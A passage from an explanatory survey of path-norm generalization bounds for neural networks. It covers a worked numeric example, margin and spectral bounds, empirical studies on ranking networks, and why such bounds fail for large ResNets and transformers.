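A network with skipped layers can't be peeled layer by layer, so the proof works backwards from the outputs one connection at a time and handles each type of neuron separately. Neurons that only add up their inputs contribute 1 to the constant for each backward step, ReLU neurons contribute 2, and each kind of max-pooling contributes another 2. With P kinds of max-pooling, the constant is therefore 3 + 2P, where the older proof had 2. Max-pooling also needed a new version of step 2, in which each of the K values entering a neuron gets its own random signs.

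The table compares the bounds for a network with 784 inputs, one output and no pooling. It leaves out constant factors and everything the bounds share.

| Bound | Year | Norm it uses | Factor | Depth 3 | Depth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 2015 | Path-norm | 2^D · √(ln d_in) | 21 | 3 × 10^15 |
| Golowich and colleagues | 2017 | Product of layer norms | √(D + ln d_in) | 3.1 | 7.5 |
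| Barron and Klusowski | 2019 | Path-norm | √(D + ln d_in) | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| Gonon and colleagues | 2023 | Path-norm | C | 3.3 | 7.9 |

### A worked example

Consider a network of depth 3, without pooling or biases, trained on 60,000 examples to sort images into 10 classes. Each image has 784 pixels with values between −1 and 1. Suppose training always produces a network with a path-norm of at most 5. The loss is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. For this loss, L = √2.

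With P = 0 and K = 1, C = √(3 ln 3 + ln(3 × 784 × 10)) = √(3.30 + 10.07), or about 3.66. Since σ = √n, the bound is

(4/√60,000) × √2 × 3.66 × 5 ≈ 0.42.

Assigning equal probability to all 10 classes gives a cross-entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30, so a bound of 0.42 on the generalization gap is not vacuous, but it is still a weak guarantee of accuracy. If the training loss is 0.10, the expected loss on new images is at most 0.52. Whenever the network picks the wrong class, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The expected error rate is therefore at most 0.52/0.69, or about 75%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

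The bound is proportional to the path-norm, so a path-norm of 10 gives 0.84 and one of 50 gives 4.2, which is worse than the loss from guessing. Quadrupling the number of examples to 240,000 halves the bound from 0.42 to 0.21, and cutting it to a tenth would take six million examples. Making the network ten times deeper at the same path-norm raises the bound only to 0.76, and width doesn't appear in the formula. The size of the bound therefore depends mostly on the path-norm, which is why the bound for ResNet-18 is so enormous.

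The limit of 5 must be set before training, so someone who trains a network without a limit and then measures a path-norm of 5 can't put that number into the bound. Golowich and colleagues describe the standard solution, which is to prove the bound for a series of limits at once, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and use the smallest one that covers the trained network. Here that is 8, which gives 0.68 plus a small allowance for proving many bounds together.

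The path-norm also limits the function's steepness, but a limit on steepness alone would give a far weaker guarantee. For the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the general bound shrinks only like n^(−1/d_in). With 784 inputs, halving the bound would take 2^784 (about 10^236) times as many examples. The path-norm bound avoids this because it also uses the fact that the function is a ReLU network with limited weights.

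### Why accuracy bounds need margins

Theorem 3.1 doesn't apply directly to the error rate. An arbitrarily small change in the outputs can change which class scores highest and turn a right answer into a wrong one, so no finite L exists.

The usual solution is to ask for more than a right answer. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive if the network is right, and larger if it is right by more. Choose a threshold γ, and define a loss that is 0 for margins above γ, 1 for negative margins, and falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 in between. This loss is never smaller than the error, and it has L = 2/γ. Gonon and colleagues use it to show that the probability of misclassifying a new example is at most

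(share of training examples with margin γ or less) + (8σ/n) · C · r/γ.

In the worked example, the second term is 0.60/γ. If 4% of the training examples have a margin of 2 or less, setting γ = 2 gives an upper bound on the error rate of 4% + 30% = 34%. A larger γ would shrink the second term, but more training examples would count as failures.

The norm has to be divided by a margin because neither indicates accuracy by itself. Multiplying all the output weights by 10 multiplies the path-norm and every margin by 10, but the network still picks the same class for every image. The path-norm's rescaling invariance doesn't prevent this, because it only covers weight changes that cancel inside the network and leave the outputs unchanged. Dividing by the margin does remove the effect. If the path-norm rises from 5 to 50 and the margin from 2 to 20, their ratio stays at 2.5.

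With inputs between −1 and 1 and no biases, no margin can exceed the path-norm, so the ratio r/γ is at least 1 for any useful γ. In the worked example, the upper bound on the error rate therefore can't go below 12%, however well training goes.

### The spectral bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved a well-known margin bound that uses spectral norms. The spectral norm of a layer is the most that its weights can stretch a list of values, with the L2 norm measuring length. As Golowich and colleagues restate it, the bound on the gap is, up to constants and logarithms,

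(B₂/(γ√n)) · (s₁ × … × s_D) · ( (a₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (a_D/s_D)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

B₂ is the largest L2 norm of any input, sⱼ is the spectral norm of layer j, and aⱼ is the sum of the L2 norms of each neuron's incoming weights in that layer. The last factor is there because limiting spectral norms alone can't give a bound that is independent of width, as Golowich and colleagues proved. Each ratio aⱼ/sⱼ is at least 1, so the factor is at least D^(3/2). With 60,000 examples, this makes the bound trivial beyond about 39 layers, even if the rest of the numerator is only as large as γ.

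Neither the spectral bound nor the path-norm bound is always better. Like the product of layer norms, the spectral bound can be huge for a network whose path-norm is zero, and it changes when we rescale individual neurons. But unlike the path-norm, it reflects how positive and negative weights offset each other within a layer.

For example, suppose each layer has 64 neurons and every weight is 1/8 or −1/8, with the signs arranged so that the layer preserves the L2 norm of its input before the ReLU. Each layer then has a spectral norm of 1 but multiplies the path-norm by 64 × 1/8 = 8, so after ten layers the path-norm of each output is about a billion. In the spectral bound, the product of the norms is 1 and the last factor is about 2,000. Inputs between −1 and 1 have an L2 norm of at most 8, so the total is about 16,000, again leaving out constants and logarithms. This is tens of thousands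 of times smaller than the path-norm, but still far too large to be useful without a vast number of examples.

Other bounds, such as those in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023), measure how far the weights have moved from their starting values.

### Barron spaces

For networks with one hidden layer, the theory also describes which functions a small path-norm makes learnable. Such a network can be written as an average over m hidden neurons, where neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ, bias bⱼ and outgoing weight aⱼ. Its path-norm is then the average of |aⱼ|·(‖wⱼ‖₁ + |bⱼ|), where ‖wⱼ‖₁ is the L1 norm of the incoming weights. As m grows without limit, the average is taken over a probability distribution of neurons. Many distributions can produce the same function, and the function's Barron norm is the smallest path-norm that any of them achieves.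 Neurons that cancel each other out therefore increase a network's path-norm but not the Barron norm of its function. The Barron space contains all functions with a finite Barron norm.

Functions in the Barron space largely avoid the curse of dimensionality, in which the data or neurons needed for learning tend to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A network with m hidden neurons can approximate any of these functions with error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, regardless of the number of inputs. Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, credit Weinan E and colleagues (2022) with showing that the Barron space is the largest class of functions that networks with one hidden layer can learn efficiently in this sense.

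Their own result concerns fitting a network to n noisy measurements of an unknown function by minimizing the average squared error plus a multiple of the network's L1 path-norm. If the function is in the Barron space and has d inputs, the expected error shrinks like n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), apart from a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. For the L1 path-norm, Liu and colleagues had reached only the slightly slower rate n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)) in 2024.

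With 10 inputs, the exponent is 13/23, so reducing the error to a tenth takes about 60 times as much data. If we know only that the function has two bounded derivatives, the best possible exponent is 4/14, and the same improvement takes about 3,200 times as much. Limiting the path-norm is therefore a good way to learn functions that a network with a small path-norm can represent.

The guarantee assumes that training finds the network with the lowest penalized error, which ordinary training may not do. It also bounds only the average error on the training distribution, so a network can satisfy the bound and still be badly wrong on inputs that this distribution rarely or never produces.

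## How well do norms rank networks on data like their training data?

The path-norm ranks image classifiers better than chance and better than several other norms, but how well it ranks them depends heavily on how the networks differ from each other.

### A grid of 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings: network depth, width, optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), batch size (examples per update), weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) and dropout (switching off random neurons during training). Their main grid used three values for each setting, giving 3^7 = 2,187 networks, all trained on CIFAR-10.

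They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training data reached 0.01, and discarded the few that never reached it. Without a common stopping point, the training loss could have predicted the gap by itself. Even the tiny differences in loss that remained correlated slightly with the gap (τ = 0.149).

Their stricter average is the granulated coefficient, Ψ, on which a measure of depth alone does badly. To score a measure on learning rate, for example, they computed τ for each trio of networks that differed only in learning rate, then averaged the results over all 3^6 = 729 trios, one for each combination of the other six settings. Ψ is the average of the seven scores, one per setting.

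The table gives the results for three measures. For comparison, the last column gives the score for the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

| Setting varied | L2 path-norm | Spectral bound | Magnitude-aware sharpness | True gap plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.252 | −0.262 | 0.570 | 0.380 |
| Dropout | 0.270 | −0.762 | 0.148 | 0.657 |
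| Learning rate | 0.049 | −0.665 | 0.762 | 0.536 |
| Depth | 0.934 | −0.908 | 0.824 | 0.717 |
| Optimizer | 0.153 | −0.131 | 0.297 | 0.374 |
| Weight decay | 0.338 | −0.073 | 0.741 | 0.388 |
| Width | 0.178 | −0.240 | 0.269 | 0.360 |
| Ψ (average of the above) | 0.311 | −0.434 | 0.516 | 0.487 |
| τ over all networks | 0.373 | −0.537 | 0.484 | 0.714 |

The path-norm has a positive score for every setting, but depth accounts for much of its success. Deeper networks in this grid had smaller gaps and usually smaller path-norms. The path-norm's scores for the six settings other than depth average 0.21, which means it ranks about 60% of pairs correctly. For learning rate, it does barely better than chance. Its overall τ of 0.373 is only slightly higher than the 0.362 that a measure of depth alone would reach.

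The spectral bound ranks only 23% of all pairs correctly. Reversing its ranking would give it the highest overall τ in the table, apart from the noisy true gap. But most of its information is about depth, and the ultrasound results below show that the reversal doesn't carry over to other collections of networks.

The best of the three measures is based on sharpness, how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. It searches for the most harmful change to the weights, letting larger weights change more, and finds how large the change can get before the network misclassifies more than 10% of its training examples. A smaller limit means a sharper network. Unlike the path-norm, the measure requires the training data and many passes through the network.

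A measure can also correlate with the gap without influencing it, if a setting such as depth affects both. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated how much information a measure adds about which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two of the settings are already known. They scored this from 0 to 1 and kept the lowest score over all choices of known settings. The path-norm scored 0.024 and magnitude-aware sharpness 0.054, compared with 0.0001 for random numbers. So the path-norm adds a little information beyond the settings, but this does not show that a smaller path-norm causes a smaller gap.

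### What an average can hide

Dziugaite and colleagues argued against judging measures by their average performance, because a theory of generalization should hold for every change of setting within its scope. They looked instead for the change that each measure handled worst.

They compared pairs of settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of 2 versus 3. They trained ten networks from different random starts for each setting, which gives 100 comparisons per pair. The sign error is the share of these comparisons in which the network with the higher measure has the smaller gap, with more weight on comparisons where the gaps clearly differ. The worst-case sign error, which is the highest value over all pairs of settings, was 100% for all 24 measures.

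Ψ corresponds to an average sign error of (1 − Ψ)/2. Suppose a measure is always right for 95 changes of setting and always wrong for the other five. Its average sign error is 5%, which gives an excellent Ψ of 0.9, but its worst-case sign error is 100%.

Judging a measure by its worst case is harsh, because one odd result among thousands of changes is enough to fail it. But many of the failures were not isolated. When the researchers changed only the depth, many measures ranked the networks wrongly in most cases. On CIFAR-10, none did much better than chance even on average, whereas the path-norm scored 0.934 for depth in the earlier grid.

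Several differences between the studies could explain this. Most of the networks in the earlier grid used dropout, while Dziugaite and colleagues used none. They also tried different ranges of depth and width, including small networks that overfitted CIFAR-10 badly, and they discarded comparisons in which the difference between the gaps was within the noise. Discarding these matters a lot for some settings, such as width, where only 328 of 4,000 changes had a clear enough effect on the gap to keep. A score for width that includes the rest partly reflects how well a measure predicts noise.

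The results for learning rate also differ. Norm-based measures did better than the others there, although learning rate was the path-norm's weakest setting in the earlier grid. Both studies found that the path-norm does fairly well on average and that spectral measures do badly.

Vakanski and Xian (2021), in *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis*, trained networks to tell benign from malignant tumours in breast ultrasound scans. They varied only the depth, training 20 networks at each of seven depths, and computed 25 measures. In their main experiment, with 3,574 images and training down to 1% error, path-based and sharpness-based measures had the lowest sign errors overall. The path-norm's τ was only 0.234, which means it ranked 62% of pairs correctly, while magnitude-aware sharpness reached 0.491. Most spectral measures correlated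 positively with the gap. The one that scored −0.908 for depth on CIFAR-10 had a τ of 0.360 here, so reversing it because of the CIFAR-10 result would have ranked most pairs of ultrasound networks wrongly.

### Same test error, different path-norm

A ranking study tests whether a measure moves in the right direction when the gap changes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, instead tested whether the measure stays constant when the test error does. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 to 50,000 pictures of clothes from the FashionMNIST dataset. For each network, they computed the L2 path-norm divided by the square root of the number of training examples.

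When the networks were trained using SGD with momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, this quantity started at about 100,000 for the smallest training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. With Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate, it was close to 0.1 and no longer changed in a consistent direction. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training sets grew. Test error barely differed between the three set-ups.

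The trend can also reverse. Zhang and Louis corrupted a growing share of the training labels, which makes networks generalize worse, so the path-norm should have risen. With SGD, it rose at a learning rate of 0.1 but fell at 0.001.

They also measured this fragility with a score that can be read as the median ratio of the larger path-norm to the smaller in pairs of similar networks. The two networks in each pair share an architecture and dataset, and their test errors are within one percentage point of each other. The ratio is 4.8 for ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST but only 1.3 for Network-in-Network, a smaller architecture, on CIFAR-10, which is the lowest of the six combinations they tried. Both large ranking studies used networks of this smaller type and relied heavily on CIFAR-10, so they tested the path-norm roughly where it is most stable.

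The score doesn't account for how much path-norms differ between networks with clearly different test errors. If those path-norms differed by factors of thousands, a ratio of 4.8 would matter little. A measure can also get a perfect score and be useless, like the number of weights, which training never changes.

### Weights that keep growing

Zhang and Louis suggest that part of the instability arises after a network has fitted its training data. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its loss by making its outputs larger. Its weights may therefore keep growing after the classifications stop changing. In their experiments with ResNet-50, training accuracy reached 100% after about 114 passes through the data with Adam, and the path-norm kept rising after that. With SGD, it did so after about 27 passes, and the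 path-norm then slowly declined. They think Adam amplifies the growth and SGD restrains it.

Larger outputs can't be the whole explanation, however. They increase the margins too, so dividing the path-norm by the margin should cancel their effect, but with Adam this ratio rose as well.

Another possible cause is normalization layers, which most modern networks contain. These layers bring the values inside the network to a standard size, so doubling all the weights leading into one doesn't change the network's function. It does double the product of the weights along every path through them. The path-norm would stay the same if later weights were halved to compensate, but here they aren't.

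Zhang and Louis change the size of a network's weights without changing its function. They prove that if multiplying all the weights by a positive number never changes the function, then training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably adjusted weight decay can produce the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with ever larger weights. When they tried this on handwritten digits, the path-norm rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error hardly changed. This effect depends partly on how one computes the path-norm. With batch normalization, the most common kind of normalization, one can merge each normalization layer into the neighbouring weights after training, which cancels out the change in scale.

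Dziugaite and colleagues give a simpler example of why a norm can predict the error under one training method but not another. A support vector machine, in its basic form, is a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Training picks the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, and the size of those weights can be used to prove a bound on the error. Multiplying the weights by 10 after training increases the norm but leaves every classification unchanged, so the norm is informative only because of how training chose the weights.

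Zhang and Louis agree that optimizers affect what a network learns and that a good measure should respond to them. They object only to measures that change a lot while the error and the predictions stay essentially the same. But many of their comparisons match networks on test error alone, and networks with equal test error can behave differently, as with the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained. Differences in a measure between such networks might therefore help predict behaviour off-distribution, and Nakai and colleagues have tested related measures on shifted data. The path-norm is harder to defend in the experiment with growing learning rates, because there it changes even though the network's function should not.

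### Measuring the function instead

If the trouble comes from the weights, one remedy is to measure something about the function. Zhang and Louis favour a bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed in 2020. Imagine choosing a network's weights at random, without any training, and let P be the probability that this network happens to classify all n training examples correctly. For two classes, the bound says that, with about 98% confidence,

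error < 1 − exp( −(ln(1/P) + ln n + 9.2)/(n − 1) ).

Suppose n is 10,000. If random networks had an independent 50% chance of getting each label right, P would be 2^(−10,000) and the bound would be about 50%, which is no better than guessing. If P were 10^(−434), which is still tiny but far larger, the bound would be about 9.7%. Architectures that tend to produce simple functions make simple labellings far more likely than random ones, so the bound is low for easy data and high for corrupted labels. In tests on ResNet-50, the bound rose smoothly with label corruption and ranked three image datasets correctly by difficulty, whereas one of the better-regarded sharpness-based measures gave nearly the same values for all three.

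Calculating P exactly is infeasible, so Zhang and Louis estimate it by treating the network as infinitely wide, which leaves out some of what real networks learn. The bound also applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, not to the network that training produced. The bigger drawback for flagging a bad model is that all networks with the same architecture and training data get the same value. This makes the bound stable, but it also means the bound couldn't have separated the copies of BERT.

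In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a function-based measure that does depend on the trained network. Their "function norm" is the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting each example's average output over the classes. They paired this norm and three norms of the weights, including the L2 path-norm adjusted for depth, with several measures of sharpness. When one network in a pair was lower on both sharpness and the norm, they counted how often it still had the larger gap.

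For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this happened in 8.6% of cases with the path-norm and 1.5% with the function norm, using the same measure of sharpness. When the researchers pooled four architectures, the rates were 36.8% and 2.1%. A useless pair of measures would be wrong about half the time, so the path-norm lost most of its value once the architectures differed. The function norm was also unreliable for one network without normalization layers, a WideResNet, where it was wrong in about 31% of cases.

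This comparison may unfairly favour the function norm, because Cheng and colleagues define the gap as a difference in loss instead of error. A network with larger outputs has a higher loss on each confident mistake, so output size could track the gap in loss even if it is only weakly related to the number of mistakes.

Other evidence also favours measures based on the function a network computes. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) measured how far an image must change before the network assigns it to another class. This distance predicted generalization better when the measurement accounted for how the training images vary. Measured this way, it did better than other recent measures on a well-known benchmark.

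### A small gap can belong to a bad network

Most of these studies train networks until they fit their training data almost perfectly. The gap between training and test error is then nearly the same as the test error, so a measure that predicts one also predicts the other. This no longer holds when training stops earlier.

Vakanski and Xian ran two further experiments with only 562 ultrasound images, and stopped training when the error on a separate set of images stopped improving. In one experiment, the networks also learned to outline the tumour. The shallowest networks got 64.2% of the training images and 62.6% of the test images right, a gap of 1.6 points. Networks with three times as many blocks of layers got 94.4% and 81.6%, a gap of 12.8 points. The deeper networks did much better on the test images even though their gap was eight times as large. The path-norm had a τ of 0.339 with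 the test error but −0.357 with the gap, so it was a fair guide to which networks made more mistakes but was misleading about the gap.

Language models raise the same problem, because they rarely fit their large training sets completely. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the amount of data, learning rate, width and depth. They computed 28 measures, including the path-norm, and compared them with the gap and with translation quality on test data.

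They mainly compared measures of the size of the weights with measures of the shape of the weights' spectrum. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and the squares of those amounts, called eigenvalues, make up its spectrum. During training, the weights become correlated and the spectrum develops a heavy tail, with some eigenvalues far larger than the rest. Researchers often describe the tail by fitting a power law, in which the frequency of an eigenvalue x is proportional to x^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Multiplying the whole matrix by 10 makes any norm ten times larger but leaves α the same.

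Measures of size generally followed the gap during training, but they tended to rank the transformers in the wrong order for translation quality, with larger norms going with better translations. The ultrasound result was the reverse, since the path-norm predicted the test error correctly but got the gap wrong. Several measures of shape ranked the transformers correctly. Reversing the rankings from the measures of size would also work for these transformers, but Yang and colleagues advise against it because the correlations have the opposite sign in other collections.

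Measures of shape have weaknesses too. When the researchers added networks trained with very large learning rates, the overall trend could be the opposite of the trend within each group of similar networks (Simpson's paradox). Varying the depth did not test the measures, because translation quality hardly changed between four and eight layers.

### Larger models and transformers

There is little evidence about the path-norm itself for transformers. The theorems' definition doesn't cover attention, so any path-norm computed for a transformer is a substitute without the same guarantees. Cheng and colleagues left the path-norm out of their tests on vision transformers, which process images, because they saw no natural way to extend it.

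Sharpness, the most successful idea on small image classifiers, has not carried over well to other settings. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation between ordinary sharpness and the generalization gap in GPT-2, so sharper networks had smaller gaps. GPT-2 is an early language model, trained here on Wikipedia articles with the AdamW optimizer. Adjusting sharpness for the size of the weights may not fix this problem. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) cites earlier work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found little or no correlation between a size-adjusted sharpness and generalization on larger datasets and models.

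*A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) includes a test on the unembedding matrices of language models with three billion weights. This matrix turns a model's internal values into a score for each possible next word. Its stable rank, which appears in a norm-based bound, is the sum of its squared stretching factors divided by the largest squared factor. The stable rank stayed at about 15 to 20 and did not separate the models that overfitted from those that generalized. The effective rank, another summary of the stretching factors, did separate them when the researchers trained the models with an optimizer called Muon.

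## Why do the bounds break down for large models?

Gonon and colleagues measured a path-norm of 1.3 × 10^30 for ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The path-norm would have to be about 10^29 times smaller for the bound in Theorem 3.1 to be informative. Everything in the bound except the path-norm and the loss constant L comes to 0.060, using a slightly sharper treatment of max-pooling than the theorem's. Cross-entropy has L = √2, so a path-norm of 10 would give a bound of 0.85. A bound of about this size would be useful because ResNets typically have a training loss between 1 and 2 on ImageNet.

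| Network | Bound divided by L and the path-norm | L1 path-norm | L2 path-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.060 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 250 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.072 | overflow | 110 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.082 | overflow | 2.0 × 10^8 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.11 | overflow | 2.9 × 10^9 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.13 | overflow | 8.9 × 10^10 |

"Overflow" means the calculation exceeded the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, about 3.4 × 10^38. The bound on the error rate, which divides the path-norm by a margin, was also uninformative for ResNet-18, whatever margin was chosen.

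The L2 path-norm rises almost a billionfold from ResNet-34 to ResNet-152, although the deeper networks are more accurate on ImageNet. This doesn't quite show that the norm misranks generalization gaps, because deeper ResNets usually fit their training data better too. ResNet-34 also uses a different building block from the deeper networks, so depth isn't the only difference. Gonon and colleagues suggest looking for bounds based on the L2 path-norm because its values are much smaller. Such a bound would also have to depend on width, because a small L2 path-norm doesn't by itself limit a deep network's capacity.

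Pruning lowers the path-norm, because deleting a weight removes every path that runs through it. When ResNet-18 was pruned in repeated rounds, with the remaining weights retrained each time, its path-norm fell by a factor of about 3 to 10 per round. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks were more accurate on test images than the original, which means much of the original path-norm was unnecessary for good performance. After 19 rounds, however, the path-norm was still about 10^17, which is 10^16 times too large for a useful bound.

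### Where the 30 orders of magnitude come from

The path-norm ignores cancellation between positive and negative paths, which matters a great deal in a wide network. In the earlier example with 64 neurons per layer and weights of 1/8 or −1/8, each layer multiplied the path-norm by 8 even though it didn't amplify its input. More generally, if each neuron has m incoming weights of about 1/√m in size with random signs, the path-norm grows by a factor of about √m at each layer, and this growth compounds with depth, while the values in the network stay roughly the same size.

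A rough calculation suggests that this could account for nearly all of ResNet-18's path-norm. Each neuron has between 147 and 4,608 incoming weights, depending on its layer. Multiplying the square roots of these numbers across the 18 layers gives about 5 × 10^27 for each output, or 5 × 10^30 for all 1,000 outputs. The measured path-norm is 1.3 × 10^30. The match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores skipped layers and treats trained weights as random.

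The path-norm also treats all paths as active at once. If half the neurons in each of 17 hidden layers are off for a given image, only one path in 2^17, or about 131,000, is active. Excluding the inactive paths would then remove only about five of the 30 orders of magnitude, and max-pooling accounts for at most one more.

This slack is hard to remove from the proof because the bound must hold for every network with the same path-norm. In some of those networks, all the paths are active together and none cancel, for example when all the weights and inputs are positive. Gonon and colleagues propose replacing the path-norm with the steepness expected on typical inputs, which would account for both cancellation and inactive paths. They also think the bound could be improved for convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at many positions in an image.

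Bounds based on other norms also worsen with depth. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) considers a bound that multiplies the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). If each layer preserves lengths in r directions and maps all others to zero, no layer amplifies its input, but the number of training examples the bound requires still grows like r^L, where L here is the number of layers. With r = 10 and 18 layers, that is about 10^18 examples.

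### Norms that grow with the training set

A bound that is far too large could still correctly describe how generalization improves with more data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this with five-layer networks that classified handwritten digits. They trained each network with one example per update until it fitted 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10.

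As the number of training examples n increased, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43). However, the weights' distance from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to n. This growth more than cancelled the 1/√n factor in two well-known bounds, including the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues, so both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the test error to about 37% of what it had been but made the bounds almost five times as large.

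The bounds behaved better when the researchers used larger batches, so this growth isn't inevitable. It also may not extend to the path-norm, which they didn't measure. Gonon and colleagues saw no clear trend in the L1 path-norm of ResNets as the training set grew. If the path-norm stays constant, the bound shrinks like 1/√n, but it starts at 10^29, so this is too slow to help in practice.

### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

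Theorem 3.1 limits the gap for every network in a class at once. Most norm-based bounds use this approach, called uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the approach itself was at fault and constructed a case in which it provably fails.

Each input in the example has two parts. The first is a signal that points one way for class +1 and the opposite way for class −1. The second is random noise, with many more coordinates than there are training examples. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one training step, which sets the weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

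On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the score of the correct class. The input's noise has almost nothing in common with the noise stored in the weights, so it hardly affects the score, and the classifier is nearly always right. On a training input, the noise matches the copy of it stored in the weights, which adds about 32 more to the score.

Reversing the noise in every training input, while keeping the signals and labels, changes the score of the correct class to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the entire reversed dataset wrong. Yet this dataset was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original, because the noise is symmetric.

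A uniform bound has to hold for every classifier that training produces on typical datasets, and on each of those datasets. However one defines "typical", some dataset and its reversed version will both be included. The classifier trained on the first has almost no error on new data but 100% error on the second, so a bound on the difference between the two errors must be close to 100%. Shrinking the class of classifiers doesn't help, because the result holds even if the class contains only those that training produces and all of them have a tiny true error.

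Something similar happens in an ordinary ReLU network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden neurons to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell steadily with more data. But when they projected each training point onto the other sphere and relabelled it accordingly, the network misclassified all of the projected points. The boundary between the classes was accurate overall but bent around each training point. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn simple large-scale boundaries with many small irregularities, which make a uniform bound useless but rarely affect a random test example.

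These results concern training without an explicit penalty on the weights, and Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that uniform convergence may still work with one. This leaves open whether training with a path-norm penalty could produce networks that are both accurate and covered by an informative bound. The experiments of Gonon and colleagues include no such network for ImageNet.

### Attempts to rescue uniform convergence

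The proof also depends on bounding the difference between true error and training error in both directions. The problematic classifier has low true error but high error on a dataset it was not trained on. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that this failure is not worrying, because a guarantee only needs to exclude the opposite case, low training error with high true error. But existing proofs bound both directions, and it is not obvious how to make them bound only one.

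Zhou and colleagues study linear regression with a few useful inputs and a vast number of junk inputs. Many sets of weights fit the noisy training data exactly. With enough training data, the set with the smallest L2 norm predicts new data almost as well as possible, despite fitting the noise. A bound that covers all weights with at most this norm is useless, because the largest gap between their training and test error grows without limit. But Zhou and colleagues prove an accurate bound for weights that have a low norm and also fit the training data perfectly, and in their setting neither property is sufficient alone. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, a follow-up from 2021, develops this approach further for predictors with zero training error.

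*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies uniform convergence to a surrogate instead of the trained predictor. The surrogate is a simpler predictor that behaves much like the trained one, and the differences between the two are bounded separately. In linear regression, the surrogate can be the predictor that training would have produced if the labels had contained no noise. Nagarajan and Kolter had already raised an objection to this kind of argument. In their own example, deleting the noise part of the weights gives a classifier with a good bound, but that bound does not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes.

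Both replies succeed in models much simpler than a deep network. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that such results need either a surrogate or a restricted setting, and that a gap remains between them and tight bounds for modern networks on real data.

### No formula is accurate for every task

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives a different argument, which applies whether or not a formula relies on uniform convergence. It proves that no formula using only the training set, the trained network and the class of functions it came from can accurately estimate the error for all training methods and all tasks, if the networks can memorize at least twice as many examples as the training set contains.

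Suppose a class of networks can label 1,000 images in every possible way, and training on 500 of the images produces a network that fits them perfectly. If the network also labels the other 500 correctly, its error over all 1,000 images is zero. But if the true labels of those 500 came from coin tosses, the network gets about 250 wrong, and its error is about 25%. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so the formula gives the same estimate, which must be wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

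Gastpar and colleagues show that, for networks that fit their training data, any formula that is accurate in the first kind of case fails on about half of all combinations of task and training method. Even a formula that uses full details of the training method has limits. If the method has a built-in preference that makes it learn certain tasks well, then under some technical conditions no formula can estimate its error accurately on all tasks. A held-out test set avoids this problem because it contains labels that training did not use.

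Gastpar and colleagues list path-norm bounds among those the first theorem arguably covers, but they accept that others may interpret it differently. Real photographs don't have random labels, so a bound could be accurate on natural tasks and fail only on artificial ones. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound should specify which tasks or training methods it is meant for. The theorem is about estimating error accurately, so a measure could still rank networks well on natural data.

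### Transformers

Theorem 3.1 doesn't apply to transformers, mainly because of attention. In an attention layer, each position in a text receives a weighted average of values from other positions. The layer computes the averaging weights anew for every text, so a path through it has no fixed product of weights to add to the path-norm. The layer's steepness also has no fixed limit, because the averaging weights can change more abruptly as the incoming values get larger.

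One can still limit a transformer's steepness by first limiting the size of the values inside it. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) does this layer by layer, using the fact that the averaging weights add up to 1, and then calculates a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. It leaves out layer normalization, a standard component of transformers.

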